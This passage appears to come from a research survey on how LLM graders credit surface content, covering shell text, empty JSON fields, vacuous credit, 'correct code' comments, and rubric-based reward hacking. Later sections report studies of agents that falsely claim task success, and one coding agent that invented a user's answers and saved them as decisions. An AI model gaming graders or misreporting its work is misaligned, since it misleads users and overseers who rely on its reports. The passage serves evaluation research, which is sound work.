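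Llama 3 8B improved on every benchmark, greatly on AIME but barely on GSM8K, while Qwen2.5-7B got worse on all of them. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B went from passing about one in eight outputs to passing seven in eight.

Majority voting can't be expected to fix this kind of error. If a grader passes a given output with probability $p$ each time, and the samples are independent, the chance that at least three of five samples pass it is

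$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}p^k(1-p)^{5-k}$$

For $p = 0.8$ this is about 0.94, and for $p = 0.2$ it is about 0.06. Voting makes the grader's usual verdict more frequent, so it reduces occasional errors but increases habitual ones. It can't turn a grader that usually rejects an opener into one that usually accepts it, so most of Qwen2.5-7B's collapse on GSM8K must come from the instruction to reason. But the study changed the prompt and the number of samples together, so it doesn't give separate figures for the two.

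### Shell text in student essays

Essay writers used scaffolding that fits any question before LLM graders existed. Researchers at the Educational Testing Service call the words that organise an argument "shell" and its claims and evidence "meat". *Identifying High-Level Organizational Elements in Argumentative Discourse* (Madnani, Heilman and colleagues, 2012) gives an example from an essay about whether grizzly bears once lived in Labrador. The student writes that "there are some logical mistakes" in the argument, a phrase that a student could memorise and use about any argument. The student also makes a specific objection, that the explorers' accounts date from the nineteenth century.

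Madnani and colleagues built a program to identify shell word by word. It combined hand-written patterns with a statistical model whose inputs included how common each word was across essays on different questions. On 50 essays, the program found 67% of the words that an experienced essay scorer had marked as shell, and 56% of the words it flagged were also marked by the scorer. A second person given the same task found 80% of the scorer's words, and 69% of the words that person marked matched the scorer's. Even people do not fully agree on which words are shell, and a grader that deleted everything the program flagged would remove a good deal of real argument.

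In *Length of Textual Response as a Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategy*, Bejar, VanWinkle and colleagues (2013) asked whether shell earned students marks they didn't deserve. They ran a shell detector on more than 200,000 essays from the GRE, an American test for graduate admissions, and used it to choose essays for rescoring. They found no evidence that shell had affected the original scores. The original scores were generally lenient, since the essays received lower marks when rescored.

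This result doesn't contradict the one for LLM graders, because a GRE essay with a lot of shell normally has some argument in it too, whereas "Thought process:" is all shell. It does show that establishing whether a grader rewards boilerplate requires comparing scores with and without it, not just finding it in outputs. Not all automatic graders have this weakness. Willms and Padó (2022), in *A Transformer for SAG*, attacked a short-answer grader that was likely to reject answers missing syntactic and semantic information. That grader was a smaller neural network from before the spread of LLM graders.

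### Fields that exist but contain nothing

Many tasks ask for an output in fixed parts, such as a report with set headings, a table, or an object in JSON, a text format that pairs field names with values. A model can supply every part and leave some of them without content. Suppose the report on the 412 adults had to be a JSON object with a "limitations" field. A format checker, an ordinary program, can confirm that the field exists and holds a string of text.

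| Value of "limitations" | Format checker | Required content |
|---|---|---|
| (no such field) | Fails | Missing |
| "" | Passes | Missing |
| "To be completed" | Passes | Missing |
| "As with any study, there are some limitations." | Passes | Missing |
| "All participants came from one hospital." | Passes | Present |

A developer can make the checker reject empty strings and a list of common placeholders. The grader has to catch the generic sentence in the fourth row, because no such rule will catch it.

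None of the studies discussed so far measures how often graders pass empty JSON fields, blank table rows or placeholders inside an otherwise complete output. The nearest measurements are Zhao and colleagues' rates for whole outputs that contained only a blank space, which GPT-4o passed 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 passed 27% of the time, or only the heading "Solution:", which GPT-4o passed 25% of the time. In their prompt, the reference answer came directly after the slot for the output, so a grader faced with an empty slot might have mistaken the reference for the student's work. In a long report, the fields around an empty one could either make the gap more obvious or lead the grader to assume that the rest is equally good.

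The trivia and search experiments suggest that graders would miss a fair number of empty fields. Even the best trivia graders were poor at noticing that part of an answer was missing, and an empty field is also an omission. The passage on business architects that GPT-4 accepted as relevant was largely questions and headings.

There is also some evidence about generic content from real exams. Schneider, Schenk and Niklaus (2023), in *Towards LLM-based Autograding for Short Textual Answers*, had GPT-3.5 assess the answers of 55 students in two courses, and read all of its assessments. It rated vaguely related content more favourably than human graders did. Its criticism could also be vague, for instance that an answer lacked detail, without specifying which detail. They don't report how often it overrated vaguely related content, and GPT-3.5 is now a very old model, so the study is a reason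 to run the test on current graders but doesn't estimate what it would find.

Some empty fields pass because the criterion is poorly worded. If the criterion is "includes a limitations section", a heading with nothing under it arguably meets it, and the rubric's author should have required a named limitation. Other fields should be empty. In a patient's record, an empty list of allergies is correct for somebody who has none, but a model that never checked could leave the same empty list. The grader can only tell the two apart if it has the patient's notes.

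## Claims and general remarks credited as the required content

A general remark on the right subject is harder for a person to spot than an empty field, because it reads like part of an answer. In Fan and Yoon's stent case, the model remarked that guidelines differ between regions, and the grader accepted this as if the model had asked where the patient lives. The remark is relevant and presumably true, but the model didn't ask that question, and it also gave no check-up schedule.

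The fault may lie with the rubric or with the grader. If the criterion says "considers the patient's location", a remark about regional differences arguably meets it, so a pass would be the rubric author's mistake. If the criterion says "asks for the patient's location", a grader that passes the same remark has credited the model with a question it never asked.

### Vacuous Credit

Fan and Yoon call the error Vacuous Credit. It occurs when a grader gives a high score on a criterion even though the response omits the information or action needed to satisfy it. They found graders giving this credit to empty assurances, generic safety advice and defensive qualifications. The share of a response's reward that comes from the error is

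$$v = \frac{\sum_{k \in C} e_k\, m_k\, w_k}{P}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and the grader's verdict $m_k$ is 1 for a pass. $e_k$ is 1 if the response completely omits the required content, and 0 otherwise. $P$ is the total weight of the criteria that describe something desirable, as in the weighted sum for rubric scores. The set $C$ contains only criteria that require specific information or a specific action. It excludes criteria that describe faults, because a response can avoid a fault by saying nothing.

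A misled grader gave a score of 1.0 to the earlier template, which has nothing under its "Limitations" heading. The limitation has a weight of 4 out of 10 and the response omits it completely, so $v$ is 0.4. Subtracting $v$ from the reward leaves 0.6, the score the response deserved.

The subtraction doesn't always recover the deserved score, because $e_k$ is 1 only for complete omissions. A response that supplies half of what a criterion requires, or supplies it incorrectly, adds nothing to $v$ even if the grader was wrong to pass it.

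### Deleting the evidence

Finding a vague remark in a response that passed doesn't show that the grader was wrong, since the required content may be elsewhere in the response. Fan and Yoon tested the link directly by removing that content and grading the response again. They took 1,000 responses that a model had produced in training and that had received credit. GPT-5.5, a stronger model than the graders in the test, then made two edited copies of each:

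- In one copy, it deleted all the information or actions needed for a target criterion and kept the generic statements.
- In the other, it deleted statements that did nothing to meet the criterion and kept the required content.

Two cheaper models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4-mini, graded the original and both copies with the same prompt as in training. The table gives the percentage of target criteria that each grader had passed in the original and passed again after the edit.

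| Grader | Required content deleted | Generic statements deleted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |
| Perfect grader, perfect edits | 0% | 100% |

The second column is the control. Deleting text that shouldn't matter still turned 5% to 7% of the graders' passes into fails, perhaps because their verdicts vary or because the edits otherwise damaged the response. Deleting the content that should have decided the verdict raised that share by only 11 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini, and by 25 points for GPT-5.4-mini. So the required content had some influence on both graders, but most of the passes didn't depend on it.

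These percentages cover only criteria that the grader had already passed once, so they are not false-positive rates for ordinary failing responses. An edited response also keeps everything the model wrote around the missing part, which probably makes the grader less likely to fail it than a response that never addressed the criterion.

Some of the original passes may also have been undeserved. In those cases there was no required content to delete, so the grader would naturally give the nearly identical text the same verdict. The second pass would still be wrong, but it would be weak evidence of how deletion affects grading. If 30% of the original passes were undeserved and the graders repeated all of them, the retention rate for the deserved passes would be 74% for GPT-4o-mini and 57% for GPT-5.4-mini.

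The main weakness is that another language model, GPT-5.5, made the edits, and the paper reports no human check of them. If GPT-5.5 left part of the required content in a response, the grader may have been right to pass it. If a fifth of the edits failed in this way and the graders passed every one, the pass rates for the remaining edits would be 77.5% and 62%. Failed edits could explain the whole result only if they made up 82% of the edits for one grader and about 70% for the other, which seems unlikely for a task this simple.

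A vaguely worded criterion is more of a problem, because GPT-5.5 had to decide what the criterion required before deleting that content, and a grader could reasonably read it more loosely. A human expert would need to check a sample of the retained passes to tell how many were due to the wording.

The test also has no copy with both kinds of text deleted, so it doesn't show whether the outputs that still passed did so because of the generic statements or because the graders would have passed almost anything on the subject.

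### What the wrongly credited responses lacked

A response can also fall short of a criterion without omitting it completely. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) sorts a much larger set of errors by what the grader overlooked. The team, at the data and evaluation company Scale AI, trained models to answer medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger open-weight model, as the grader. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same responses. The researchers counted a pass from the training grader as wrong if all three panel members rejected it, which gave 53,447 wrongly credited criteria.

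For each case, GPT-5.4 read the criterion, the training grader's reason for passing it and the panel's three reasons for rejecting it. It then wrote one sentence on the logical structure of the mistake, without mentioning the medical or scientific content. The team grouped these sentences into six kinds of error under three headings, and a smaller model, GPT-5.4-nano, assigned each case to one of the six.

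Of the errors, 36.0% fall under "partial compound", 34.6% under "implicit-as-explicit" and 29.4% under "imprecise verification". The criteria and responses in the table are invented examples based on the study of 412 adults. The table's shares for incomplete lists and substituted concepts are calculated by subtraction.

| Heading | Error | Share | Criterion | Response that fails it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
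| Partial compound | One of several parts is missing | 32.9% | States the sample size and names a limitation | "The study enrolled 412 adults." |
| Partial compound | The list is too short | 3.1% | Names three limitations | Two limitations |
| Implicit-as-explicit | The grader infers an unstated claim | 17.9% | States that the result may not hold at other hospitals | "All the participants came from one hospital." |
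| Implicit-as-explicit | The reason or qualification is missing | 16.6% | Recommends a larger study and explains why | "A larger study is needed." |
| Imprecise verification | The response gives a related concept instead | 8.3% | States how many people enrolled | "In all, 380 people completed the study." |
| Imprecise verification | The response only shares the topic | 21.1% | States the sample size | "The number of participants affects how far we can trust the result." |

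The stent case is either an unstated-claim error or a shared-topic error. These two kinds make up 39% of the errors (about 21,000 cases) and are the closest to surface content. In the other kinds, the response usually supplies part of what the criterion requires, or a related fact. The 39% is only a rough guide, because shared-topic errors also include cases where the grader failed to check whether a specific claim was accurate.

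The kinds also overlap. For example, a recommendation without its reason could equally count as a two-part criterion with one part missing. Language models wrote the descriptions and assigned the labels, and the paper gives no figure for how often people agreed with them. The three headings are probably more useful as a list of mistakes to look for than as an exact measure of how common each mistake is.

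The grading prompt already included an instruction against the most common error: if a criterion has several parts, the grader should return true only if the response meets all of them. Grading every criterion in a single call probably does not explain why the graders overlooked some parts. When the team graded the medical criteria one at a time in a separate comparison with human experts, agreement changed by less than 1.5 percentage points.

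GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of errors was nearly the same for both. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that the errors reflect basic limits of rubric grading rather than the weaknesses of one model. They may be right, but the two graders also worked from the same kinds of rubric, and the same model described both sets of errors, either of which could make the mixes look alike.

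Some criteria require only a general remark. In a sample of the medical rubrics from the same study, 8.4% of the total weight was for safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor. A stock sentence deserves credit under these criteria, and it becomes surface content only when the grader also counts it towards a criterion that requires something specific, such as a named warning sign.

### The same error against human labels

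*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) provides a check based on human labels rather than a panel of models. Two groups of annotators independently labelled 2,458 output-criterion pairs, and the researchers resolved the disagreements. The outputs were long research reports and records of coding agents at work. Annotators had to reject an output that discussed a related topic but omitted a required number, comparison or conclusion. They also needed positive evidence that an output met the criterion before passing it, even if it seemed reasonable and contained no visible violation.

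The team tested 18 graders, including several leading models of early 2026, and read the reasons the strongest ones gave for their incorrect judgments. They found two main types of error. In "partial satisfaction", the grader treated fragments of evidence as if they met the whole criterion. In "requirement expansion", it failed an output for lacking something the criterion never required. The paper doesn't report how many errors were of each type.

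In one example, which the paper simplifies from a real case, a coding assistant has a hidden instruction never to reveal passwords or keys. When a user asks for a key, the assistant refuses and explains that it has a strict rule against exposing secrets, which reveals the hidden instruction. The criterion was that the assistant should not quote or paraphrase its instructions. The grader passed the response because the assistant had refused to reveal the key, which is true but relevant to a different criterion.

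Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the best grader on research reports, with a balanced accuracy of 94.7%, compared with 91.7% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 91.4% for GPT-5.4. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of met criteria that the grader passes and the share of unmet criteria that it fails. It doesn't separate false positives from false negatives, but the team's reading of the errors gives some idea of the balance between them. On research reports, Gemini and GPT-5.4 often accepted partial reasoning or near matches, while Claude was strict about facts and formatting. On coding records, GPT-5.4 was stricter than the other two, which sometimes overlooked missing steps.

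These three graders also made their mistakes on mostly different items. Their sets of errors overlapped by an average of 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding. This is compatible with the similar mixes of error that Mahmoud and colleagues found, because two graders can make the same kind of mistake on different criteria.

### False positives by grader

Before training, Mahmoud and colleagues compared candidate graders on answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts. They measured the candidates against the majority vote of the reference panel and checked each panel member against the other two.

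| Grader | False positives, medicine | False positives, science | False negatives, medicine | False negatives, science | Agreement, medicine | Agreement, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (panel) | 1.5% | 1.8% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 97.2% | 96.9% |
| GPT-5.4 (panel) | 1.0% | 1.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 95.5% | 95.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (panel) | 3.8% | 2.7% | 0.9% | 1.1% | 95.3% | 96.2% |
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 4.1% | 3.0% | 2.9% | 92.6% | 93.0% |
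| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 2.4% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 7.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% | 1.2% | 91.0% | 90.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.0% | 5.7% | 4.5% | 3.5% | 90.4% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5-nano | 7.7% | 13.0% | 2.9% | 2.2% | 89.4% | 84.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 19.8% | 6.8% | 4.4% | 82.9% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 31.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% | 61.9% | 67.5% |

These error figures are shares of all the verdicts, although the paper calls them false-positive and false-negative rates. In every row, the three figures for each subject add up to 100%, within rounding. The actual false-positive rate is the share of false positives divided by the share of criteria that truly fail, so it is higher.

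The paper doesn't give the share of failing criteria in this test, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. On a separate set of prompts, the panel gave the same small model about 25% of the available reward in medicine and 30% in science. If about 70% of the criteria in the table failed, GPT-4o-mini's false-positive rate would be about 15% in medicine and 28% in science, and GPT-OSS-120B's would be 7% and 8%. Qwen3-30B-A3B would have passed roughly half of the criteria that should have failed.

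All seven graders outside the panel made more false positives than false negatives in both subjects. In medicine, GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the panel almost equally often, but GPT-5-mini made about 50% more false positives than GPT-OSS-20B.

The panel can also be wrong. The team compared the graders with medical and science experts on a different set of answers, using macro-F1, which averages a grader's accuracy on passes and on fails so that the more common verdict doesn't dominate. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5. These scores confirm that GPT-4o-mini is the weaker grader but give little reason to prefer a panel member to GPT-OSS-120B. Some of the passes that the panel rejected may have been deserved, particularly among those from GPT-OSS-120B. Requiring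 all three panel members to reject a pass reduces the risk of rejecting it wrongly but doesn't remove it.

### A comment that declares the code correct

General remarks at least concern the subject of the task, while a compliance claim may add only an assertion that the work is right. The clearest controlled evidence on such claims comes from code, because a researcher can add a comment to a program without changing what the program does.

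Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, used solutions people had submitted to a programming contest for beginners. They chose 200 problems in each of five languages (C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go), with one correct and one incorrect solution per problem. The incorrect programs ran but gave wrong answers. The researchers removed all existing comments and added the comment "correct code" at the top of each program. The graders saw the task and the program, but no reference solution or test results. The prompt told them to reason through the logic and then reply "correct" or "incorrect".

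The table averages the pass rates over the five languages. The rate for incorrect programs is the false-positive rate.

| Grader | Incorrect, no comment | Incorrect, with comment | Correct, no comment | Correct, with comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.5% | 51.5% | 86.5% | 92.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.5% | 18.5% | 43.8% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.8% | 44.7% | 79.7% | 88.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.6% | 37.4% | 66.0% | 82.3% |
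| Llama 3.1 70B | 20.8% | 43.3% | 52.6% | 79.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.9% | 34.4% | 20.9% | 54.1% |

The comment raised every grader's false-positive rate by 8 to 25 percentage points. Llama 3.1 70B passed about twice as many incorrect programs with the comment as without it. GPT-4o's rate rose less, but it already passed two fifths of the incorrect programs without the comment.

The comment also raised the pass rate for correct programs, often by about as much. It seems to have made the graders more likely to answer "correct" without making them much worse at telling good code from bad. Overall accuracy therefore changed little, even though more incorrect programs passed. Accuracy fell from 73% to 71% for GPT-4o and stayed between 72% and 73% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For Llama 3.1 70B it rose from 66% to 68%, because that grader had been failing so many correct programs.

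The wording of the claim mattered a great deal. The team also tried longer comments that credited the code to an expert, such as one saying that an expert developer wrote it and that it guarantees a correct solution. Averaged over the five languages, these comments changed the pass rate for incorrect programs by at most about 2 percentage points. This is surprising, since several of them also state that the code is correct. One possible explanation is that "correct code" contains the exact word the grader must choose for its verdict, but the experiment didn't test this.

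A grader's stated reasoning doesn't always reveal the influence of the comment. In one case, a grader that had rejected an incorrect program passed it after the comment was added. Its analysis of the code was sound, but the verdict didn't follow from it.

The researchers also asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to write test cases for each Python task and use them to judge the program. The model worked through the cases in text without running the code. With this method, the comment raised the false-positive rate from 30.3% to 37.0%, compared with a rise from 36.5% to 48.2% under the original prompt. But when the comment was absent, the new method passed only 63.8% of correct programs, down from 79.7% under the original prompt.

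All six graders date from 2024 or early 2025, so the rates may not hold for current models. The failing outputs also differ from the stent response, because an incorrect program is a real attempt with a mistake in it, and only the comment is surface content. The experiment therefore measures how much a claim of compliance can help a flawed attempt, not how often a rubric grader would pass a response that claims compliance without attempting the work, as happened with the physics response whose statement that it had presented the derivation earned full marks.

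## Agents that report a task as done

A grader that judges an agent usually has only the transcript, so it has to infer whether, for example, a customer's order really changed. When a grader reads a program with "correct code" written at the top, it has the program itself and could find a bug in it.

Unfinished work earns credit only if the agent claims to have finished it and the grader accepts the claim. There is now good evidence that agents often make such false claims, but the evidence on how graders respond to them is less clear.

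### How often agents claim a success they didn't achieve

Advani uses the term "false success" for cases where an agent claims to have completed a task but the state of the environment shows otherwise. Advani looks for false success in two benchmarks. One, tau2-bench, simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, with a language model playing the customer. After each conversation, a program compares the final state of the environment with the state the task required.

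Eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, produced the 9,876 conversations, of which 1,730 failed. Advani sorted the failures by searching the agent's last message for set phrases. "Successfully" or "you're all set" indicated a false success, and "I cannot" or a transfer to a human indicated an honest failure. Messages with both kinds of phrase, or neither, counted as ambiguous. Human labels agreed with this sorting in 91.5% of a sample of 200. The table's last column is calculated from the paper's counts.

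| Domain | Conversations | Failures | False success, share of failures | False success, share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 9.8% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 10.5% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 0.4% |

(The paper's introduction gives a range of 44–52% for airline and retail, but its abstract gives 45–48%, which fits the counts better.)

The phrase search doesn't check which action the agent claimed, so an agent that cancels one order, truthfully says so and forgets a second order also counts as a false success. Some of these agents did part of the task and reported the whole task as done.

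Who has control may explain the telecom figure. In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the records ("single control"), whereas in telecom the simulated customer can check the state independently ("dual control"). A customer whose phone still doesn't work presumably says so, and the agent then either keeps trying or openly gives up. Advani offers this explanation only as a hypothesis, because the benchmark has just one dual-control domain, with 15 false successes, and that domain differs from the other two in more than who has control.

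False success made up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Its reasoning tended to consist of arguments that the action should have worked, with no check of whether it had.

The other benchmark, AppWorld, tests coding agents on personal apps such as email, payments and music. When an agent finishes, it writes a status of "success" or "fail" to a database, and unit tests check what it changed, so the labels don't depend on anyone's choice of phrases. The four models are old, and GPT-4o is the best known of them.

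Two of the four agent designs sometimes wrote "fail" as their status. Of their failed runs with a status, 1,425 out of 1,879 (75.8%) were marked "success". That share falls to 49% if the 1,042 runs in which these agents stopped without writing a status also count as failures. For someone reading the status field, the share of reported successes that were false is more useful, and it is about 71% by the paper's counts.

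The other two designs wrote "success" every time they wrote a status, 2,602 times in all. A scorer that only checked whether the status field contained "success" would have passed all of those runs.

### Whether graders noticed

Advani gave about 300 of the tau2-bench conversations to five graders and asked whether the agent had completed the task. The table shows each grader's AUROC, the chance that the grader gives a higher failure score to a randomly chosen false success than to a randomly chosen real success. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect grader scores 1.

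| Grader | Full record | Closing message removed | All the agent's messages removed | Full record and task specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.55 | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| o3-mini | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.55 | not tested |

The graders did very poorly, and several did no better than guessing. Neither a checklist nor an instruction to go through the conversation turn by turn helped much. The comparison uses only about 200 conversations (the rest are honest failures), so differences of a few hundredths may be noise.

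The paper's explanation is that graders take a confident closing message as evidence of completion. Part of the evidence comes from comparing false successes with honest failures. The agent failed in both cases, so a good grader should reject both and prefer neither, giving an AUROC of about 0.5. The graders' AUROCs were between 0.18 and 0.30, so they usually rated the false success as more complete. This shows that the agent's statements influenced them somewhat. But in an honest failure the agent tells the grader that it failed, which naturally makes the failure easier to reject.

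A small rewriting test is better evidence because it changes only the final message. GPT-4o rewrote the final message of 50 honest failures to report success confidently, and left the tool calls unchanged. One agent had said it couldn't process a refund and would transfer the customer. The rewritten message said it had processed the refund and the money would arrive in three to five days. As graders, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each changed their verdict on 11 (24%) of the 45 conversations that had originally contained an explicit admission of failure.

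A confident message does sway these graders, but it can't be the main problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved a little when the closing message was removed, but it still graded poorly. With everything the agent said removed, all five graders scored between 0.48 and 0.61. They couldn't determine from the tool calls and results alone whether the task had succeeded.

The paper concludes that the graders had enough information and failed to use it, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.632 with the full task specification and 0.640 without it. That comparison isn't quite right, because the 0.640 comes from the test without a closing message. The same prompt without the specification scored 0.576, so the specification may have helped slightly. The paper also says the graders received the full record, but the only format it describes cuts each tool result off after 300 characters. If the graders read that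 version, some of the evidence may have been missing.

The AppWorld test of graders is harder to interpret. The graders received only the list of calls that the agent had made to the apps, and the best AUROC was 0.54. All 200 runs in the test had failed, half with a false claim of success and half with an honest report of failure, so a perfect grader would have rejected them all and also scored about 0.5. This makes the 0.54 weak evidence for Advani's conclusion that the graders again failed to detect false success. The results for Claude Sonnet 4.5, between 0.27 and 0.37, are more informative, because they mean that it tended to rate the false successes as more complete than the honest failures.

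The paper suggests that graders take a long, complicated series of calls as a sign of success. This is plausible but untested, since the paper doesn't report how the graders' scores varied with length. On the easiest tasks, false successes averaged 23 calls and honest failures 37, so a preference for long sequences would have favoured the honest failures. On hard tasks, false successes were longer, averaging 51 calls against 34 for honest failures.

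Advani also trained a simple classifier on the words in the tau2-bench records. It reached an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen, much better than any of the graders. The paper also says the classifier finds four to eight times as many false successes as the graders for the same amount of human review, but this comparison isn't valid. When each flags 10% of conversations, the classifier finds 72% of false successes and the best grader finds 13%. However, the reported precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test set and 45% of the grader's. At 45%, even a perfect grader that flags 10% of conversations can find only 22% of the false successes.

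### Twelve correct calls out of thirteen

A retail conversation from the same benchmark shows that a grader can miss a failure even when it has the tool calls and the customer's goal. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) describes a customer who asks how many T-shirt options the shop has and wants all pending T-shirt orders changed to purple, size S, v-neck and polyester. The agent verifies the customer's identity from a name and postcode, lists the options, and ends with "Both modifications have been completed successfully." The customer leaves satisfied. Twelve of the agent's 13 tool calls were correct, but it left one of the pending orders unchanged.

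The conversation received these scores:

- 7 out of 7 from an LLM grader that read the whole record, including the tool calls and the goal
- 7 out of 7 from an LLM grader that played the customer and read only the conversation
- 5.5 out of 7 from three people who rated how the service felt
- 0 from the program that checked the result

Averaging over tool calls would have given the agent a score of 92%, but the customer asked for all the orders, and one of them will contain the wrong shirt.

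The grader with the full record could have caught this only by finding every pending order that included a T-shirt and checking whether the agent had modified each one. Looking for errors would not have worked, because a call that the agent never made leaves no error message. Thakur and colleagues' best trivia graders had the same difficulty with omissions on a smaller scale.

The paper doesn't specify whether the neglected order was one of the two the agent claimed to have changed. If it was a third order, the agent's sentence was true, and the grader went wrong by treating a report about two orders as an answer to a request about all of them.

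Bodhwani and colleagues ran 25 agent configurations through 3,691 conversations, of which 40.2% failed. They counted a score of 5 or more as acceptance.

| Scores from | Share of accepted conversations that had failed | Share of all conversations that had failed | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM grader with the full record | 20.0% | 40.2% | 0.73 |
| LLM grader with the conversation only | 32.7% | 40.2% | 0.49 |
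| Three people, on a separate sample of 150 | 57.5% | 57.3% | 0.44 |

The grader with the full record accepted 1,460 conversations, 292 of which had failed. About 1,485 conversations failed in total, so its false-positive rate was roughly 20%. It also rejected about 47% of the conversations that had succeeded, so its errors did not all come from leniency.

Bodhwani and colleagues conclude that access to evidence, not the capability of the model, determines whether a grader is reliable. Their comparison doesn't isolate access, because the two graders also had different instructions. They told the grader with the full record to put policy and task resolution ahead of politeness, and told the one without it to rate how the conversation felt.

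The same caution applies to the human raters. They gave a high satisfaction score to 40 conversations, and 23 of those had failed, which is no better than picking conversations at random. But they were asked to rate satisfaction, not whether the task was done, and were told that an agent can feel great without solving the problem. A developer would therefore be wrong to conclude that a grader can detect finished work because it agrees with customer satisfaction scores.

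Checking only that the conversation reached a normal end helps even less, because 96.5% of the failed conversations ended normally and would have passed.

These errors partly average out when a developer only wants to know which agent is better. The full-record grader ranked the 25 configurations in nearly the same order as the program did, with a rank correlation of 0.94. But when two agents' real success rates differed by less than 10 percentage points, the grader preferred the worse agent 31% of the time, compared with 0.9% for larger differences.

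### A failure visible in the last picture

In robotics, the result is often visible. In *RUIBench*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave two coding agents, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex running GPT-6 Astra, control of robot arms, mostly in simulation. They set the agents 30 tasks, such as building a house from blocks or lining up dominoes. A run doesn't stop when the robot reaches the goal, so the agent has to decide when to declare the task done. It can also give up. A program determines success from the objects' recorded positions and doesn't tell the agent the result.

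The team then gave a separate grader, GPT-6 Astra, the last camera images each agent had received, along with the task instruction and a hint. The grader did not see the earlier history or the agent's claim.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended with a completion claim | 94.6% | 91.8% |
| Completion claims that were false | 26.0% | 21.8% |
| Failed runs that ended with a completion claim | 82.1% | 70.9% |
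| False claims that the separate grader rejected | 70.2% | 80.9% |
| True claims that the separate grader accepted | 95.4% | 98.7% |
| False claims made without another look at the scene | 69.7% | 92.1% |

The agents almost never gave up, so a claim of completion was very weak evidence of success. When a claim was false, the agent's own record usually already contained an image showing this. Codex used the same model as the grader, so its errors weren't caused by the model being unable to recognise a fallen domino.

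In two of the published examples, Codex reported a fault but still declared the task done. In one, it reported that it had placed four upright dominoes in a chain and that one had fallen over during handling. In the other, it reported that the chess knight it had placed was lying on its side. A grader that read these messages carefully could have rejected both claims of completion without a picture.

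Unlike the agent, the separate grader had no history of plans and attempts, had one question to answer, and had to give a verdict on the images. The experiment doesn't show which of these differences mattered. The detection rates also cover only 23 of the 30 tasks. The team left out six whose outcome is hard to see in a final image, such as playing a tune on a xylophone, because the grader rejected many true completions of them, and a seventh because neither agent succeeded at it. So a grader can use visible evidence that the agent ignored, but it may do badly where the outcome isn't visible.

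The customer-service graders also had evidence, but mostly didn't benefit from it. Some of the gap may be due to the models, since GPT-6 Astra is far newer than GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4.5. I suspect the kind of evidence matters too. A final image shows the state of the table directly, while a grader reading a list of tool calls has to work out the final state from a series of changes, including any change that should have happened and didn't. Letting the grader look up the final state in the database would remove that step.

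Bai and colleagues also tested a version in which the software told the agent, after a grasp or a placement, whether that action had worked. A further version also retried failed actions automatically. The share of failed runs that ended in a completion claim was 87.5% with no checks (14 of 16), 81.2% with reports (13 of 16) and 75.0% with retries (15 of 20). Each version had only 60 runs. The share was lower with retries than with no checks because more runs failed, although there was one more false claim. As with the T-shirts, a run can consist almost entirely of correct actions and still not finish the task.

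### Coding agents in everyday use

Benchmarks can exaggerate the problem, because their designers choose tasks that agents often fail. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by the non-profit AI research lab Transluce, examines real work instead. It uses coding sessions from Transluce's own agent traffic and from *SWE-chat*, a public dataset of sessions in which open-source developers used coding agents on their own projects.

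The study counts a session as "overselling" if the agent's messages would lead a reasonable user to think the work is better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the record supports. Overselling includes claiming that tests pass when the agent never ran them, leaving an error out of a summary that reports success, and describing work it never did.

| Sessions | Number | Any overselling | Severe overselling |
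|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 4,788 | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| Transluce's own | 3,627 | 5.7% | 0.1% |

In one severe case, a planning tool was supposed to ask the user questions and record the answers. The tool was broken and returned an empty reply 16 times. The agent made up an answer each time, saved the answers in a file as the user's decisions, and presented a summary of them. The user then asked where the answers had come from. A grader that checked for a file of recorded decisions would have found a completed one.

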